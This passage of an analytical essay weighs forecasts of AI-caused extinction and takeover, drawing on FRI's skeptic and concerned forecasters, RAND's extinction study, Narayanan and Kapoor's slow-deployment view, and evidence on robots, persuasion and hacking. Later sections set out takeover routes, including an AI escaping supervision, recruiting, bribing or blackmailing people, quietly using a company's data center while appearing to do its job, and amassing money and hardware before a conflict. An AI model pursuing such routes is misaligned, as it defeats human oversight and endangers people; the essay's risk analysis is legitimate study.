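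Some people also live far from anything an attacker would aim at. Rosenberg and colleagues say the difficulty of killing people in remote areas may be one reason the skeptics rated existential catastrophe so much less likely than mass death. James, another skeptic, thought superintelligence would take longer to arrive than people expect, would then take time to become misaligned, and would then need a long time to kill all humans. He said his view would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

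The rest of the case concerns the AI's motive. Flint asked why an AI would kill people who had become "entirely irrelevant and insignificant," given the effort and the damage to the Earth, and suggested that it might just as well subjugate them or cooperate with them on unequal terms. On this view, a stronger AI has less reason to exterminate people because they are less of a threat to it. Blake compared humans to cockroaches, which people kill in their homes, but he knew of no society that had tried to kill them all. Ash pointed out that violence takes energy and time and puts the attacker at risk, which is one reason predators choose their attacks carefully. Gus put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15% and suspected that a few fellow skeptics would find that high.

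### RAND's attempt to find a way

In May 2025 RAND, a US research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, a RAND physical scientist who worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, describes the project in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread, and then tried to disprove this.

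They ignored the question of whether AI would want to kill everyone and asked only whether it could. Only the death of every human counted. They worked through three threats that people commonly regard as existential:

- For nuclear war, they found no plausible way for AI to overcome the existing constraints and cause extinction.
- For engineered disease, they couldn't tell whether extinction was likely and couldn't rule it out. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would need a separate way to reach them.
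- For deliberate heating of the planet, they found a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of their hypothesis, though it was unclear to them what AI would contribute.

They concluded that in all three cases extinction was implausible unless someone intended it, and that even then the attacker would face significant constraints. An AI would need to have extinction as its objective, gain control of key physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough to succeed, and keep operating after the people who maintained it were gone. Vermeer still thought it plausible that someone could create an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps without meaning to.

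The study supports the skeptics' view that extinction would be difficult to cause, but gives less support to anyone who thinks it is practically impossible. The team set out to show that no convincing extinction scenario exists, but found one that might refute that claim and another they couldn't rule out. They considered the threats mostly one at a time, while acknowledging that a capable attacker might combine them. They also doubted the value of probability forecasts for this kind of risk, so their results don't help choose between the 2022 superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the experts' 3%.

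### The replies

The Existential Risk Observatory answered a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that RAND gave no reason why a future AI would confine itself to three methods humans know about, and that the researchers were trying to predict the plans of something much smarter than they are. A commenter replied that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the natural first step for a critic is to name a strategy RAND missed.

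How much a failed search for a workable method should lower our estimate that one exists depends on how good the search was. Suppose we start at 50%. If the researchers had a 90% chance of finding a method that existed, our estimate should drop to about 9%. If they had only a 30% chance, because the method depends on science nobody has done yet, it should drop only to about 41%. Skeptics who reason from current weapons are in roughly the second position when judging an AI that arrives in 2080, though this reasoning doesn't give the high-risk side positive evidence that a method exists.

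The Observatory's better argument is that an AI could take control before causing extinction. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about one in 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants. Once in control, an AI could bring about extinction by any means and over any length of time. It could first change what makes killing everyone hard today, such as isolated communities that can hide and governments that can organize a defense.

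I would not put much weight on the one-in-8,000 figure. The Dutch faced an invading army that had already shown its strength, and Allied armies ended the occupation five years later. An AI takeover would have to last, with no outside power to undo it. But the example shows that the number of deaths needed to end organized resistance can be a tiny fraction of the number needed for extinction, which is enough for the Observatory's point.

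Extinction could also soon follow disempowerment. An expert in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* thinks humanity could lose all its power and then die out, either quickly after an AI goes rogue or gradually. The expert thinks this could be more likely than not.

The concerned group also answered the argument about motive. Riley thought that an AI misaligned enough to kill 60% of humanity would very likely not care about sparing the rest. It might kill them to take their land and energy, to remove a nuisance, or as a side effect of huge building projects. Xander argued that an AI would be shortest of resources when it first expanded into space, so leaving people in control of Earth's resources would hinder it most then. Vincent expected early systems to destroy the centers of human power first. People might then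 be useful for a while, but the AI would probably stop providing for them eventually.

Flint's argument and these replies partly cancel out. Suppose that finding and killing the last survivors would cost $1 trillion. That is about 1% of the world's yearly output now, but 0.01% for an AI running an economy a hundred times as large. As the AI grows, the cost becomes trivial, but so does the benefit, because scattered survivors can hardly threaten it. Arguments about deliberate extermination therefore do little to show whether a very strong AI would kill the survivors. Harmful side effects require no motive, and they get worse as the AI builds more. Cockroaches are also a convenient example for the skeptics because they do well around people, unlike many of the large mammals the concerned group had in mind.

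RAND's team said that none of its three scenarios could happen by accident. But those scenarios begin while people still run the world, whereas the side effects Riley describes begin after people have lost control.

### How much of the gap is about the last survivors

FRI's forecasts provide a rough test of how much the "killing everyone is hard" argument matters. The median skeptic gave a 1% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median member of the concerned group gave 32%. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the two groups disagree about more than whether a very small number of people would survive.

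The final forecasts of existential catastrophe were 0.12% for the skeptics and 20% for the concerned group. The skeptics therefore consider existential catastrophe about one-eighth as likely as mass death on this scale, while the concerned group considers it about five-eighths as likely. The concerned group's forecast is 32 times the skeptics' for mass death and 167 times theirs for existential catastrophe, a ratio about five times as large. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the gap between the groups' forecasts of existential catastrophe is already present in their forecasts of whether AI would kill most people.

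This is crude, partly because a slow existential catastrophe might never kill 60% of people within any five-year period. Still, the difficulty of reaching the last survivors seems to explain less than half of the disagreement, and the rest must come from doubts about the earlier stages.

A separate survey in the same study asked for the chance of different kinds of extinction by 2100:

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned group |
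|---|---|---|
| AI causes it intentionally | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 0.01% | 3% |
| Humans cause it by misusing AI | 0.03% | 0.5% |

The two groups are furthest apart on intentional killing by AI, where the concerned group's figure is 600 times the skeptics'. They are closest on humans misusing AI to kill everyone, where it is about 17 times the skeptics'. The skeptics gave all three causes very low figures.

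### The next thousand years

The two groups look much closer when the time horizon is longer and the outcomes are broader. At a participant's suggestion, FRI asked about a cluster of bad outcomes that included all three kinds of extinction, a 50% fall in the human population because of misuse or misalignment, and a drop in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10 because of misuse, misalignment or accidents.

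| When one of these outcomes happens | Skeptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any point in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to nearly 40%, not 30%, because the medians come from separate questions. The pattern over time is clearer than any single figure. If no disaster on this list happens by 2100, the skeptics' numbers imply about a 13% chance of one in the following century, higher than their figure for this century. The concerned group's numbers imply about 5%, because its members think the danger comes early and that a world that gets through it will probably have solved the problem.

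In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, FRI's research director, reads this as a disagreement about timing. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, went further and suggested that even the skeptics weren't confident things would go well and just thought they would take longer to go badly. That seems only partly right to me. The skeptics' three figures for extinction by 2100 add up to 0.06%, less than one-hundredth of their 7.6% for the whole cluster. For the concerned group, the same sum is 15.5%, nearly half of the cluster. The skeptics were mostly forecasting disasters that people survive, some of which would come from people misusing AI, without any takeover. They gave one such outcome, a large fall in well-being by 2100 because of misuse, a 4% chance, compared with the concerned group's 2%.

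The 30% and 40% figures show that both groups take AI seriously as a source of long-run harm, but not that the skeptics expect AI to eventually defeat humanity.

The question about displacement is closer to a question about control. The median member of the concerned group expected AI to become the primary force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic expected it by 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "Never," which Rosenberg and colleagues interpret as a less than 50% chance of it ever happening. Yet the median skeptic gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100. The typical skeptic therefore expects AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking for more than three centuries before it takes the leading role in the world. Skeptics' reasons included the long tail of human tasks, AI's lack of physical capabilities, and decisions not to deploy AI widely.

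The concerned group's median date of 2045 also shows that its members distinguished takeover from extinction. It means the typical member thought displacement at least as likely as not by then, while the group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%. Combining medians is imprecise, but members must still have expected many futures in which AI takes over and people survive, some of them perhaps pleasant. We can't infer the skeptics' probability of takeover by 2100 from their date of 2450, because a median date only marks when a forecaster's probability passes 50%. A skeptic could give that date and still put the chance of AI dominance this century at 1% or 10%.

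### Which doubts also count against a takeover

An AI could take over without meeting all four of RAND's requirements. It wouldn't need extinction as its objective, since many other goals could give it a reason to want power. It also wouldn't have to operate without humans. It could rule through people who kept the power stations and data centers running, although its dependence on them would give them some leverage until robots could replace them. It would still need to persuade or deceive people and to control enough physical systems to get its way.

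According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI would have to become much better at planning far ahead on its own, concealing what it does, escaping supervision, getting into systems that act on the world and withstanding attempts to switch it off before it could escape human control. It would not have to reach isolated villages, as it would to kill everyone. Axios also reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control, but notes recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

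The skeptics' points about remote communities, human adaptability and the survival of small populations therefore apply only to extinction. People in a distant settlement can keep the species alive without having any say in what happens elsewhere. The argument that a strong AI would have no reason to exterminate us also applies only to extinction, and some of the alternatives the skeptics offered are themselves takeovers. Flint suggested subjugation, which is a takeover, and unequal cooperation, which could easily become one. Blake's remark that an AI need not defeat humanity to use it leaves open who would be in charge.

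Ash's argument about the costs of violence counts against any plan that needs a war, whether the aim is extermination or control. It is weaker if an AI can get what it wants through persuasion, money or a small show of force.

Gus thinks an AI is unlikely to want human extinction, but this is only a partial reason to doubt permanent disempowerment, because an AI could have many more reasons to want power than to want everyone dead. Slow deployment, missing physical capabilities, and the response of governments and rival AI systems are reasons to doubt both outcomes. The superforecasters' 5% estimate for permanent disempowerment must be based mainly on these reasons.

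## Would powerful AI be put to use slowly?

The typical skeptic expected powerful AI to exist for centuries before it became the main force in the world, partly because people would be slow to put it to work. This belief is easy to accept but hard to turn into a forecast of risk, because it could be about a system's capabilities, how people use it, or what it has access to.

Suppose an AI system can find flaws in banking software better than any human expert. That capability exists as soon as the developer finishes training the system, even if nobody outside the company has heard of it. Use is how many people and organizations rely on the system, and for how much of their work. Access is what the system can reach and change, such as an email account, a company's code or the controls of a power station. A chatbot that answers questions for 500 million people has wide use and little access.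 An AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) might work for only 200 engineers inside an AI company but be able to change the code that trains the next model.

The skeptics argue that AI will gain power slowly because it will be put to use slowly. An AI can't control systems that nobody has connected it to, so if banks, hospitals and ministries take decades to adopt it, it should take decades to become powerful. This argument works if AI gains access to systems at about the same pace as institutions put it to use.

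### Why skeptics expect a delay

Skeptics said a "long tail" of tasks would still need people, and compared this to the history of self-driving cars, which handled ordinary roads long before they could handle unusual situations. The 95% threshold that Rosenberg and colleagues set for powerful AI allows for such tasks.

The larger the tail of tasks that only people can do, the more it limits how much AI can speed up a project. If those tasks take up 5% of the project's time, it can go at most 20 times as fast, even when AI does everything else instantly. If they take up 30%, the limit is about 3.3 times. A long tail therefore strongly limits the speedup in work that people still do much of, but a twentyfold speedup would be enormous by historical standards.

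Habit is another source of delay. Blake said that people often wrongly predict the death of an old technology because they underestimate how attached its users are to it and how strongly older generations resist change. Ash pointed out that there are two delays, one for AI itself and another for whatever people invent with its help, including lethal technology. Ash's rule of thumb was that anything widely available in 2030 should have had a consumer market in 2023. Virtual reality might pass that test, but robots able to do human-level tasks would not.

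Some members of the concerned group found this persuasive. In the closing survey, Quentin wrote that the skeptics' most interesting and helpful point was that integrating AI into the economy would take time. Zoe wrote that this integration is much harder than producing lab demonstrations or attractive products, and that it had not yet happened to any substantial extent.

FRI also asked for the chance that by 2100 people would have developed powerful AI but not widely deployed it, "because of coordinated human decisions, prohibitive costs to deployment, or some other reason." This excluded cases where AI caused extinction. The median skeptic gave 20.4%, and the median member of the concerned group gave 4%.

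Those figures differ by a factor of five, but that difference explains little of the disagreement about catastrophe. Dividing each figure by the group's forecast of powerful AI gives the chance of limited deployment if powerful AI arrives, which is about 23% for the skeptics and 4.5% for the concerned group. Even if limited deployment were perfectly safe, it would lower the skeptics' estimate of the risk by less than a quarter, whereas the two groups' forecasts of catastrophe, once powerful AI exists, differ by a factor of more than 170. The skeptics' forecasts also imply that powerful AI, if it arrives, will probably be in wide use by the end of the century.

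Delay can matter more than permanent non-deployment because the forecasts stop at 2100. Suppose a takeover becomes possible only 30 years after powerful AI appears, and the yearly risk is constant from then on. For someone who expects powerful AI in 2030, the delay leaves 40 years of risk this century instead of 70, which cuts the risk by a little under half. For someone who expects it in 2060, the delay leaves 10 years instead of 40, which cuts the risk by about three-quarters. The same delay therefore lowers the risk by the largest proportion for people who already expected AI to come late. Some of that risk is only postponed to the next century, which fits the skeptics' higher forecasts of harm after 2100.

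### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists who took no part in the study, give the fullest published version of the slow-deployment argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world, but slowly. They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages, each with its own limit on speed. A developer invents a method, such as a large language model. Companies build products with it, such as a code editor. Individuals learn to use the products. Finally, organizations, laws and working habits adapt.

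Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last stages of putting AI to use to trail technical capability by decades in fields where mistakes can do serious harm. According to Prospect magazine, their evidence includes hospitals, where AI tools for predicting conditions such as sepsis often failed in real use. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, their view implies that much more innovation and diffusion would have to happen before AI posed a catastrophic risk.

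In September 2025 the two responded to readers in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They mainly argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, which gives societies many chances to shape the outcome. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so they think neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. Many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernizing it are obvious.

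They also write that people disagree about how fast AI is spreading partly because "deployment is not diffusion." Developers can now release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people almost at once, but that doesn't mean people will use it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently had only about 200 million a year later. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but it counted transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before.

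Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave the fifth premise of Carlsmith's argument a 95% probability, published a forecast in 2021 of AI's progress up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" and his social ones mostly wrong in direction, and say that he conceded the point in conversation with one of them. This small test of whether society is harder to predict than technology supports their view that social effects don't follow from capability alone, but it doesn't show that those effects will be slow or safe.

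The best-known reply came from the writer Scott Alexander, who had worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes far more capable than people within a few years. Alexander argued that much depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design still better ones. Narayanan and Kapoor, who had barely discussed it, answered that the research community was nowhere close to achieving it and that outside bottlenecks would hold back even a self-improving AI. In a footnote, they added that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if recursive self-improvement were achieved.

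A later critique, *ai is not normal technology*, written about a year after the original essay, grants that AI spreads slowly where safety is critical but rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion. This seems the strongest objection to their view, and it is compatible with their own guide, where they say that their economic and safety arguments overlap very little and that a reader can consistently accept one without the other. The economic argument is about barriers to diffusion, while the safety argument rests mainly on the claim that people can control AI systems without first solving the problem of giving them the right goals, and that such control isn't particularly hard. So someone who accepts everything they say about slow adoption still has to decide whether that control would work on systems already running.

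### Power before wide use

High-risk forecasters reply that a takeover could happen before AI is used throughout the economy. Vincent, in the concerned group, agreed that "rolling systems out takes a long time," but thought economic growth might remain gradual even as AI approached very dangerous capabilities. A system with the relevant skill and a way to act could break into computers or deceive officials even if most industries had not adopted it.

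AI companies are also among the heaviest users of their own strongest systems, and they use them before anyone else does. This would not show up in economy-wide measures of adoption, because each company counts as only one firm. Yet its internal systems may have access to its code, its computing hardware and the training of its next model. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risk comes with deployment still holds if internal use counts as deployment. But slow diffusion no longer provides the buffer they describe, because the users are the developer's own staff and there are few outside institutions to slow them down.

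One exchange in the study was about the effect of being able to copy AI. Kim, a skeptic, argued that many technologies feed back on themselves without causing explosive growth. Trucks carry truck parts, and computer chips help people design better chips. Kim also doubted that a shortage of clever people was holding back AI research. There are millions of them, Kim argued, and companies could already put a thousand times as many to work on AI, but choose not to because it costs too much. If an AI researcher cost about as much as a human one, the ability to copy it would change little.

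Xander, in the concerned group, answered that human researchers are slow to find, train and persuade to change careers, while a company can copy an AI system immediately. He cited an estimate that the money spent training GPT-4 would pay to run millions of copies of it. He noted that OpenAI charged customers six cents per thousand tokens, or about 600 to 700 words, in 2023. One dollar therefore bought at least 10,000 words.

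Kim replied that Google has plenty of money to hire more AI researchers and evidently doesn't think the returns are high enough. But that decision depends on what researchers cost now. A company that won't hire another thousand people at a million dollars a year each might run a thousand equivalent AI systems at a hundredth of the price. Kim had allowed for this, saying that it would be "a different story" if AI became more cost-effective than people. Their disagreement is therefore largely about the price of useful research, which people can measure.

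Dean, another skeptic, raised the better objection that data centers take time and resources to build. A human-level AI can't invent the exotic technology that would speed up construction, so the number of copies depends on how many chips already exist. This limits how fast a developer could scale up, although the limit is higher for a company that already has large data centers.

Competition can widen access further. An agent that must ask permission for every payment or file change is less useful, so a cautious company may lose business to a rival that gives its agents more freedom. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report largely accepted that such incentives would be strong. Narayanan and Kapoor describe similar competition in legal services and science, where faster work may add little value for society because competitors use AI to outdo each other and the gains cancel out.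 Such competition could also spread access quickly while output hardly changes.

Medicine is a counterexample, at least for now. Malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices all discourage doctors from letting AI make decisions, and competition hasn't removed these safeguards. AI probably gains access fastest where mistakes are easy to correct and no regulator oversees the work. Much software work meets both conditions, but little of the electricity grid does.

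Slow adoption therefore does little to prevent a misaligned system from gaining access inside the company that built it, but does more to limit what the system could do next. If few important machines and institutions are connected to AI, the system has less to take over directly, and would have to break into the rest or work through people.

### Adoption data up to late 2026

Broad measures of AI use partly support the expectation that AI would be put to use slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) and *AI and Employment* (by the economist Alex Tabarrok, August 2026) discuss the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses. The share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, as measured by the same survey question. At that pace, half of US firms would use AI by about 2031. A firm counts as an adopter whether AI does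 a great deal of its work or very little.

The share of working hours in which people use AI is a stricter measure of adoption than the share of people who use it. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, cite estimates that 40% of US adults used generative AI but that they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The figures date from 2024, so they are a poor guide to current use, but they show how much the two measures can differ.

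Large companies have moved faster than the average firm. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) reports that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%, which suggests that companies haven't yet reorganized their work to benefit. An economist would care most about the flat profit figure, but the rise in agents matters more for forecasting takeover risk, because companies generally have to give agents some access before the agents can do anything.

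Software shows the same gap between activity and results. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. Something other than writing code was evidently holding releases back, much as the skeptics would expect from the long tail.

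Adoption has been faster inside Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. A September 2026 Anthropic post on measuring the pace of AI development says that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work. The 26% figure deserves more caution than the 80% figure because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and has a commercial interest in appearing to be ahead.

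Neither figure shows that research at Anthropic is speeding up in proportion, and Demirer and colleagues' results suggest that a company could produce far more code without making much more progress. But if the figures are roughly right, an AI developer can hand over a large part of its most sensitive work to AI in a year or two. In the wider economy, the share of firms using AI at all rose by four percentage points in eight months.

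The skeptics, like Narayanan and Kapoor, expected economic effects to trail far behind capability, and so far they have. High-risk forecasters expected the most important use to be concentrated among a few developers, and Anthropic's figures fit that expectation. These observations are compatible, but the concentration of use among developers bears more directly on a takeover.

### Forecasts of 15% growth

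The two groups in the 2023 study also forecast whether AI would transform the economy by 2070. Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether the world's real output in any year up to then would exceed its highest previous yearly total by more than 15%, so a rebound from a slump wouldn't count. An economy growing at 15% a year doubles in about five years, compared with more than 23 years at 3%.

| | Skeptics | Concerned group |
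|---|---|---|
| Median chance of 15% growth by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Range | 0.1% to 11.2% | 15% to 75% |
| Participants who thought it would raise the risk of catastrophe | 5 | 5 |
| Participants who thought it would lower the risk | 2 | 6 |
| Participants who thought it would make no difference | 4 | 0 |

Even the skeptic who thought rapid growth most likely gave it a lower probability than anyone in the concerned group did. Across all 22 people, higher forecasts of growth went with higher forecasts of catastrophe (correlation 0.72). The disagreement about growth therefore looks at first like a promising crux.

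The lower half of the table shows why the answer wouldn't bring the groups into agreement. Ten participants thought such growth would be a bad sign and eight thought it would be a good one, and both groups were split. Among the skeptics, Ash would raise a forecast from 0.1% to 0.5%, while Dean would lower one from 1% to 0.7%. Flint saw no clear link, because he thought extinction would come from major misalignment. Hank, another skeptic, thought rapid growth would mean the whole world was sharing the technology AI had created, which might make it more susceptible to AI-related disruption. That is close to the high-risk side's concern about access.

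Vincent and Stella, both in the concerned group, had nearly opposite views of what the growth would mean for risk. Vincent put the risk of existential catastrophe at 60% if the growth happened and 13.9% if it didn't, because he thought economically useful AI and extremely dangerous AI have a lot in common. Stella put it at 1% with the growth and 19.8% without. She noticed that the question excluded output from AI systems outside human control, so growth of 15% would mean that people had learned to control very powerful AI. A catastrophe would then require that their methods fail on a later system and that earlier systems be unable to help them find new ones.

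Stella's reading suits the question as FRI worded it, but it makes the question a weak test of how quickly AI becomes powerful. Growth can stay low because AI is weak, because people are slow to use it, or because the most capable AI is no longer working for them. Only the first two explanations fit the skeptics' account.

The forecasts that assume the economy never grows at 15% matter most for the slow-deployment argument. In that case, Vincent puts the chance of catastrophe at 13.9% and Stella at 19.8%, each more than 100 times the median skeptic's forecast. Persuading either of them that such growth will never happen would leave most of their disagreement with the skeptics in place, and would make Stella more worried than before. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether it will happen would, on average, widen the disagreement between a typical skeptic and a typical member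 of the concerned group by about 5%.

Evidence from the next few years would help even less. FRI asked participants how they would react if US economic growth averaged at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. More than half of each group said it wouldn't change their forecast of catastrophe. Some explained that this wouldn't be very surprising, since the US economy grew that fast in the late 1990s without AI.

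## Would AI lack the physical means to win?

An AI system that took over its developer's computers would still be a program running on machines that people power, cool and repair. Several skeptics thought this dependence would keep even a very capable AI from defeating humanity. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. To overcome human resistance permanently, an AI has to act in the physical world. It must at least keep its own computers running and stop people from retaking them.
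2. That requires robots or human helpers, as well as energy, factories and, for new technology, laboratories.
3. All of these are scarce and slow to build, and people control them.
4. An AI would therefore fail, or would need so long to prepare that people could stop it.

High-risk forecasters reply that an AI could get people to act for it and could do much of what it needs through computers. They add that it could build up money and equipment before any conflict, and that robot production could grow very fast.

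### Why robots may lag behind reasoning

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that many tasks people find hard are easy to automate, while many that people find easy are not. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but building a robot that can set out and clear away the pieces in any living room has proved harder. The usual explanation is that evolution refined movement and perception over hundreds of millions of years, so people use these abilities without noticing how much computation they take.

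Rosenberg and colleagues report that skeptics expected AI to gain advanced physical abilities later than cognitive ones, and thought it would need those physical abilities to gain power over physical resources. Ash, who had seen how hard it can be to keep machines running, doubted most routes to extinction without "crazy advancement in robotics." Flint, listing the skeptics' best arguments, wrote that AI would first need "major physical penetration in our lives."

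Part of the expected lag comes from a shortage of training data. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but nobody has recorded what hands feel on a similar scale. Two skeptics told the researchers they would change their views on AI progress if AI could train on sensory data as humans do.

One of FRI's possible cruxes was whether, by January 2030, an AI system with suitable robotic hardware would be able to assemble a complicated 1:8 scale model car from ordinary instructions. Everyone in the concerned group would be more worried if this happened. Yael, for example, gave it a 33% chance and would raise the forecast of catastrophe from 17.5% to 21%. Flint gave it a 75% chance but would stay at 1.1% either way. Flint's objection was therefore about how many capable robots there would be and how much they would control, since one demonstration of skill wouldn't give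 robots control of anything.

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* answers Moravec's paradox by arguing that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because people already steer machines remotely through cameras and controls. This is a good reply if "every remote job" is taken literally, but a system could meet FRI's weaker definition of powerful AI and still be bad at controlling a robot hand. The reply also covers only control of the robot, which someone still has to manufacture.

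### How many robots there are

Factories already use many robots, but most are arms that repeat set movements in a fixed place. According to *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026), five million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, 9% more than the year before. Factories have about 152 of them for every 10,000 employees.

Humanoids are the robots closest to general-purpose machines, with arms, legs and roughly human proportions so that they can work in places designed for people. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Shipments passed 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to data from the market research firm Counterpoint in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38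 000 экземпляров* (2026). If fourth-quarter shipments only matched the third quarter's, the 2026 total would be about 54,000. That is more than three times the 2025 estimate, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different organizations.

Most of these robots don't yet do work that would give anyone power. Much of the growth came from shops, amusement parks and reception desks. Factories and warehouses were still running trials, and Counterpoint expected more noticeable growth there in the first half of 2027. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) adds that round-the-clock work in shops exposes reliability problems that laboratory tests miss, which supports Ash's point about keeping machines running. There are roughly five billion people of working age, so for the next few years an AI would have to rely on people for physical work.

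### Getting people to help

Quentin, in the concerned group, thought people could carry out an AI's plans willingly or because of bribery or blackmail. Quentin's best guess was that many loss-of-control catastrophes wouldn't require robotics.

An AI with money could do a lot of preparation by hiring people, most of whom wouldn't need to agree to anything unusual. Companies already pay people they never meet to rent out warehouses, repair generators and deliver equipment, and a contractor who gets paid on time may never ask who is behind the client. These helpers would be less dependable once a conflict is in the open, because they may stop work when they learn they have been working for an AI.

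Recruiting people who know the truth is riskier. If one person in 10,000 would knowingly help, and one in 1,000 would report the approach to someone who took it seriously, an AI that approached people at random would be reported ten times, on average, for every recruit. It would do better if it chose people carefully or was more persuasive.

A June 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues), found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is more relevant because people gave something up. If the same threefold advantage applied to recruitment, the ten reports per recruit in the example would fall to about three. But giving money to a good cause is legal and costs little, so we can't infer from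 the study how many people would take serious risks for an AI.

Helpers also need skill. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of biology laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the rest had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (about 5%) and five in the internet group (about 7%) completed the main sequence. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. In a pooled estimate, its chance of success on a typical task was 1.4 times the internet group's, with a plausible range of about 0.7 to 2.6 times.

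The trial is evidence that good instructions don't quickly turn a novice into a competent laboratory worker, as Moravec's paradox would suggest. But so few people finished that it could easily have missed a large benefit, and the models it used are now more than a year old. It also tested only one way of getting skilled workers. An AI with money could hire people who are already trained, although they would be more likely than novices to notice that something was wrong.

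### What an AI could do through computers

Quentin also argued that an AI could take many of the relevant actions entirely through computer systems. Banks, phone networks and shipping companies depend on software, and governments use computers to talk to their officials. Someone who controls these systems can move money, read private messages and give false instructions.

It is easier to stop physical systems by hacking than to run them. In May 2021 criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and restarted it within a week. It could do so because people still controlled the pumps and valves. A much stronger attacker could do more damage in many places at once, but to win it would also have to prevent repairs.

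An AI also depends on some of the systems it could attack. If it blacked out a country, it would cut power to the data centers there, unless they had their own supply. It would therefore gain more from threatening such damage or quietly controlling the systems than from wrecking them. But the threat would be weak if people knew the AI would lose its own computers too.

A government could remove much of this difficulty by giving AI systems control of physical forces. Quentin mentioned that states might misuse AI systems and then lose control of them. Figures for humanoid robots understate how many robots exist because they leave out weapons and vehicles. Denain and Rivière put drone production at about 16 million in 2025. Most drones are small and have human pilots, but a military that let AI systems command large numbers of them would be giving those systems the physical means to fight.

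### Building up strength before a conflict

In his 2022 Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued that AI could win without being much smarter than people. He set aside the question of motive and considered whether AI systems could overthrow humanity if they coordinated to do so.

His AI can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. Like Xander, he expects running copies to be cheap compared with training. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that a company could run several hundred million copies for about a year on the hardware used for training. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and about 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then rent more hardware with money they earn and research ways to run more copies on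 the same hardware.

The conclusion depends less on this estimate than it may seem. Even if the estimate is 100 times too high, the company could still run several million copies, more than ten times the number of people who worked at Intel or Google. That would be a formidable workforce for research, trading or hacking, but it would no longer rival humanity in numbers.

Karnofsky accepts that people could make things harder for AI systems by switching off the servers. But he argues that the systems would first secure a base that people couldn't easily shut down. Human allies might rent property and servers for them, or the systems might secretly use a company's data center while appearing to do their jobs. They could expand the base by earning money and buying more equipment, and it could eventually become dangerous enough that governments hesitated to attack it. He compares the AI systems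 to revolutionaries who avoid hopeless attacks until they can act together.

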